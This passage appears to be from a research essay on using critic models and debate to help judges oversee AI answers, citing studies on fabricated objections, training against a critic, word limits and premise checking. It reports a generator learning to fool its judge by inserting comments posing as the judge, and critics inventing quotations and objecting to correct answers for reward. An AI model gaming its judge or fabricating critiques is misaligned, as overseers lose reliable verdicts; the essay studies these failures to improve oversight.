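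The mathematics results suggest another reason for caution. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 in consultancy, and 0.746 in debate. The consultant's speeches made the judge worse, and adding the critic only returned it to roughly its answer-only score.

### Objections to correct answers

Elasky and colleagues count an objection as fabricated when the critic rejects a correct answer. This happened in 0.8% to 1.7% of the logic debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. These rates look low partly because most answers were correct and most critics agreed with them. A judge who has just read an objection needs to know how often objections are mistaken, which is the last column here:

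| Critic | Wrong answers it accepted | Debates with a fabricated objection | Objections that were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 1.7% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 3.5% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 3.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 10.7% | 33% |

A third of the weakest critic's objections were to correct answers. Every critic missed faults more often than it fabricated objections, and two accepted about half of the wrong answers. The count of fabricated objections leaves out critiques that reject a wrong answer for a wrong reason, so the share of critiques with an invented fault may be higher.

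Some fabricated objections began as misreadings. In one logic puzzle, the critic, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out the right rule and predicted the exact row of numbers in the answer. It then misread a 6 in the answer as a 7 and objected that the 7 was illegal. It repeated this objection after the answer's author quoted the row again. In a programming problem, Qwen3.5-122B traced a correct program step by step but skipped a line that reduced a counter, so its trace ended in the wrong result. It also repeated its objection after the author pointed out the line it had skipped.

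Elasky and colleagues think fabricated objections are more common in code because a false trace looks plausible to a judge who isn't running the program. In a grid puzzle, the judge can check a false rule against several worked examples. Most natural arguments are like code in this respect, because they seldom come with examples that would quickly expose a false objection.

Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from reply turns, even though a reply can expose a misreading. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, without making the judge more accurate overall. Replies may have helped so little because the critics were usually right when they objected, and because some did not withdraw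 their objections when they were wrong. The two sides also spoke simultaneously, so neither could answer what the other said in the same round.

### Training against a critic

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on models that had not trained against the judge. Training is a harder test because a model can learn which mistakes its judge makes. In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model played both generator and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the generator's reward was the share of votes it won, with the rest going to the critic.

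Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while the accuracy of its answers peaked and then fell. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answers were right.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator kept most of what it had learned. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. This two-point gain is small, and the paper's statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability is more useful, because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so don't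 know when to stop training.

The critiques were often poor. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critiques included invented quotations from the solution and false claims that the generator had misread the problem.

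Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept a dishonest critic. In a post about the study, they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They discard the critiques after training and keep only the generator's first answer, so a false critique does no harm if the generator still learns to answer correctly. This reasoning doesn't apply when a person reads critiques to decide whether to deploy a patch, because they act on what the critic says.

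Invented quotations are easy to catch, because a program can search the solution for each quoted passage and warn the judge when it isn't there. The program would not catch a genuine quotation that the critic had taken out of context.

Letting the generator reply to the critic helped the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest in that setup, and the generator's accuracy came close to what it reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, replies showed no benefit in early experiments, which matches the result from Elasky and colleagues. A reply may be worth adding mainly when the judge is too weak to spot a bad critique without help.

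Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's answers improved in that study too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the Wells study could already solve most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by shortening its reasoning. This may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and data.

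Answers can improve while verdicts get worse, because training only requires that better answers receive higher rewards on average than worse ones. A judge that rejects nearly everything can still meet this requirement if it rejects good answers slightly less often than bad ones. Someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right would learn almost nothing from such a judge.

### What a word limit costs

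Kenton and colleagues got their results only after limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every time, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

The complete critique of the patch has about 40 words, so it fits easily. Other faults need much more room:

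> The patch makes a shared library round each price to a whole cent. The payment module adds up the rounded prices, but the refund module rounds only the total. A refund can therefore differ from the payment by a cent. When that happens, the nightly accounting check halts all transfers.

This takes about 50 words but includes no evidence. To check it, a judge would need to see code from the library, both modules and the accounting check, and quoting it all could easily exceed 150 words. A critic under the limit can ask the judge to take its word, but Elasky and colleagues found that critiques do not help judges who treat them as testimony. Or it can raise a smaller fault that it can prove in the space. A generator trained against such a critic might learn that faults spread over several places go unpunished.

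Accuracy was similar under all three word limits, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Even 50 words may therefore be enough for most errors in competition mathematics, where a solution often fails at a single line. But many faults in natural arguments involve more than one passage. To show that "safe" changes its meaning, for example, a critic has to quote two passages and explain the difference.

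Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may keep the critic from explaining subtle errors, and they want a less restrictive way to balance the game. One option would be to count only the critic's own words toward the limit and let the critic attach as many checked quotations as it needs. The critic could still overwhelm the judge with irrelevant passages, so this would need testing.

### Checking a critique premise by premise

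A critique is itself an argument, so a judge can reconstruct it and check its premises. The objection about the payment module would become:

1. The tests do not cover the payment module.
2. The patch could cause a fault in the payment module. (unstated)
3. If a patch could cause a fault in a module that its tests skip, passing the tests does not show that it is safe. (unstated)

The judge can check the first premise against the test files and ask a programmer about the second. Someone who rates the whole objection at once has to weigh both premises together, and may overlook the second because nobody stated it.

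*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human critics also misread their targets fairly often. It examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Its engine, the predecessor of GAAR, wrote out the stated and unstated premises of each criticism, and fifteen graduate students then rated the criticisms and 1,748 premises for truth. By their ratings, 15.2% of the weaknesses that reviewers listed were wrong or rested on a false premise, and the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

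Eight models from 2024 and 2025 rated the same material. Their F1 for finding misinformed review points ranged from 0.38 to 0.48, and their kappa with the human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.38. The students did not agree closely with each other either, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.489 even after they rechecked the cases on which they differed.

Checking by premise produced much better agreement than rating the whole criticism:

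| Model | F1, whole criticism | F1, by premise | Kappa, whole criticism | Kappa, by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.218 | 0.481 | 0.182 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.137 | 0.466 | 0.124 | 0.402 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.157 | 0.462 | 0.120 | 0.261 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.146 | 0.298 | 0.091 | 0.176 |

The gain in F1 is partly due to the scoring. In the premise-by-premise version, a criticism counts as misinformed if any of its premises is false, which probably makes misinformed criticisms more common. A high F1 is easier to get when they are common. A model that called every criticism misinformed would have an F1 of 0.26 if 15% of them were misinformed, and 0.46 if 30% were. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, roughly doubled or tripled, so checking each premise does seem to help.

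The comparison also leaves out the hardest cases, because the students skipped the premises of any reconstruction they thought was not faithful enough. They gave the reconstructions an average of 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, but the same engine often misrepresented premises when Ryu and colleagues later tried it on other kinds of argument. A judge who checks the premises of an unfaithful reconstruction is checking claims the critic never made.

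The rule that one false premise makes a criticism misinformed is also too strict when a reviewer gives several reasons that each support the criticism independently. Ryu and colleagues tried averaging the premise scores, but this did not consistently improve agreement.

Criticisms that gave no reasons were the hardest to check, with F1 scores between 0 and 0.24. The researchers attribute about a third of the disagreements on them to criticisms that were value judgments or had no support. With only 92 such criticisms, the exact scores are unreliable, but the pattern makes sense because a reviewer who says only that a paper is unconvincing gives the judge no premise to check. An overseer could reasonably require critics to give reasons just so that the judge has something to check.

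Claude Sonnet 4's F1 on criticisms with reasons rose from 0.403 to 0.493 when it was given the authors' reply, but the reply made no difference on questions. The models were not given the papers' figures or appendices, so the replies may have helped by supplying missing facts. Elasky's judges could already see the whole problem, which may be why they gained nothing from replies.

### From code and mathematics to natural arguments

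Most of the evidence for critics comes from tasks with an answer key, where a critic has to prove something different than in a natural argument. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A critic who finds a faulty step has therefore undercut the solution without showing that the answer is wrong, and the judge has to solve the problem independently to find out. In a natural argument, people can usually check the conclusion only through the reasons given for it, so undercutting those reasons may be enough to justify withholding approval.

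Scoring by the final answer can also hide bad criticism. Elasky and colleagues describe a mathematics problem in which the critic accepted the most important step of a solution without checking it. The answer was right, so the critic would have received full credit. A critic that did the same with a safety argument would approve the conclusion even though nobody had checked the most important step.

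Even in code, the answer key can be wrong if the task is worded ambiguously. Elasky and colleagues first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found that debate raised the rate at which judges approved wrong answers from 30%, without a critic, to 90%. They attributed this largely to problems with the tasks. An automated review flagged 57% of the tasks, most often for ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge approved them, so the test marked all three wrong.

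Researchers can repair or drop such tasks, but not the arguments that an overseer needs to judge. Words like "safe" have several reasonable readings, and a critic who is rewarded for winning can choose the one that makes the answer look worst.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and a judge on a labelled sample of the intended task before relying on them. Natural arguments are hard to label reliably, as the moderate agreement among Ryu and colleagues' students shows. One way around this is the method behind CriticGPT, which its developers chose partly because they wanted something that would work on open-ended tasks. People could take arguments that experts consider sound, insert a false premise or remove a necessary one, and record what they changed. They could then score the critic on whether it finds the change and explains why it matters, and use the unaltered arguments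 to measure how often it reports a fault that isn't there.
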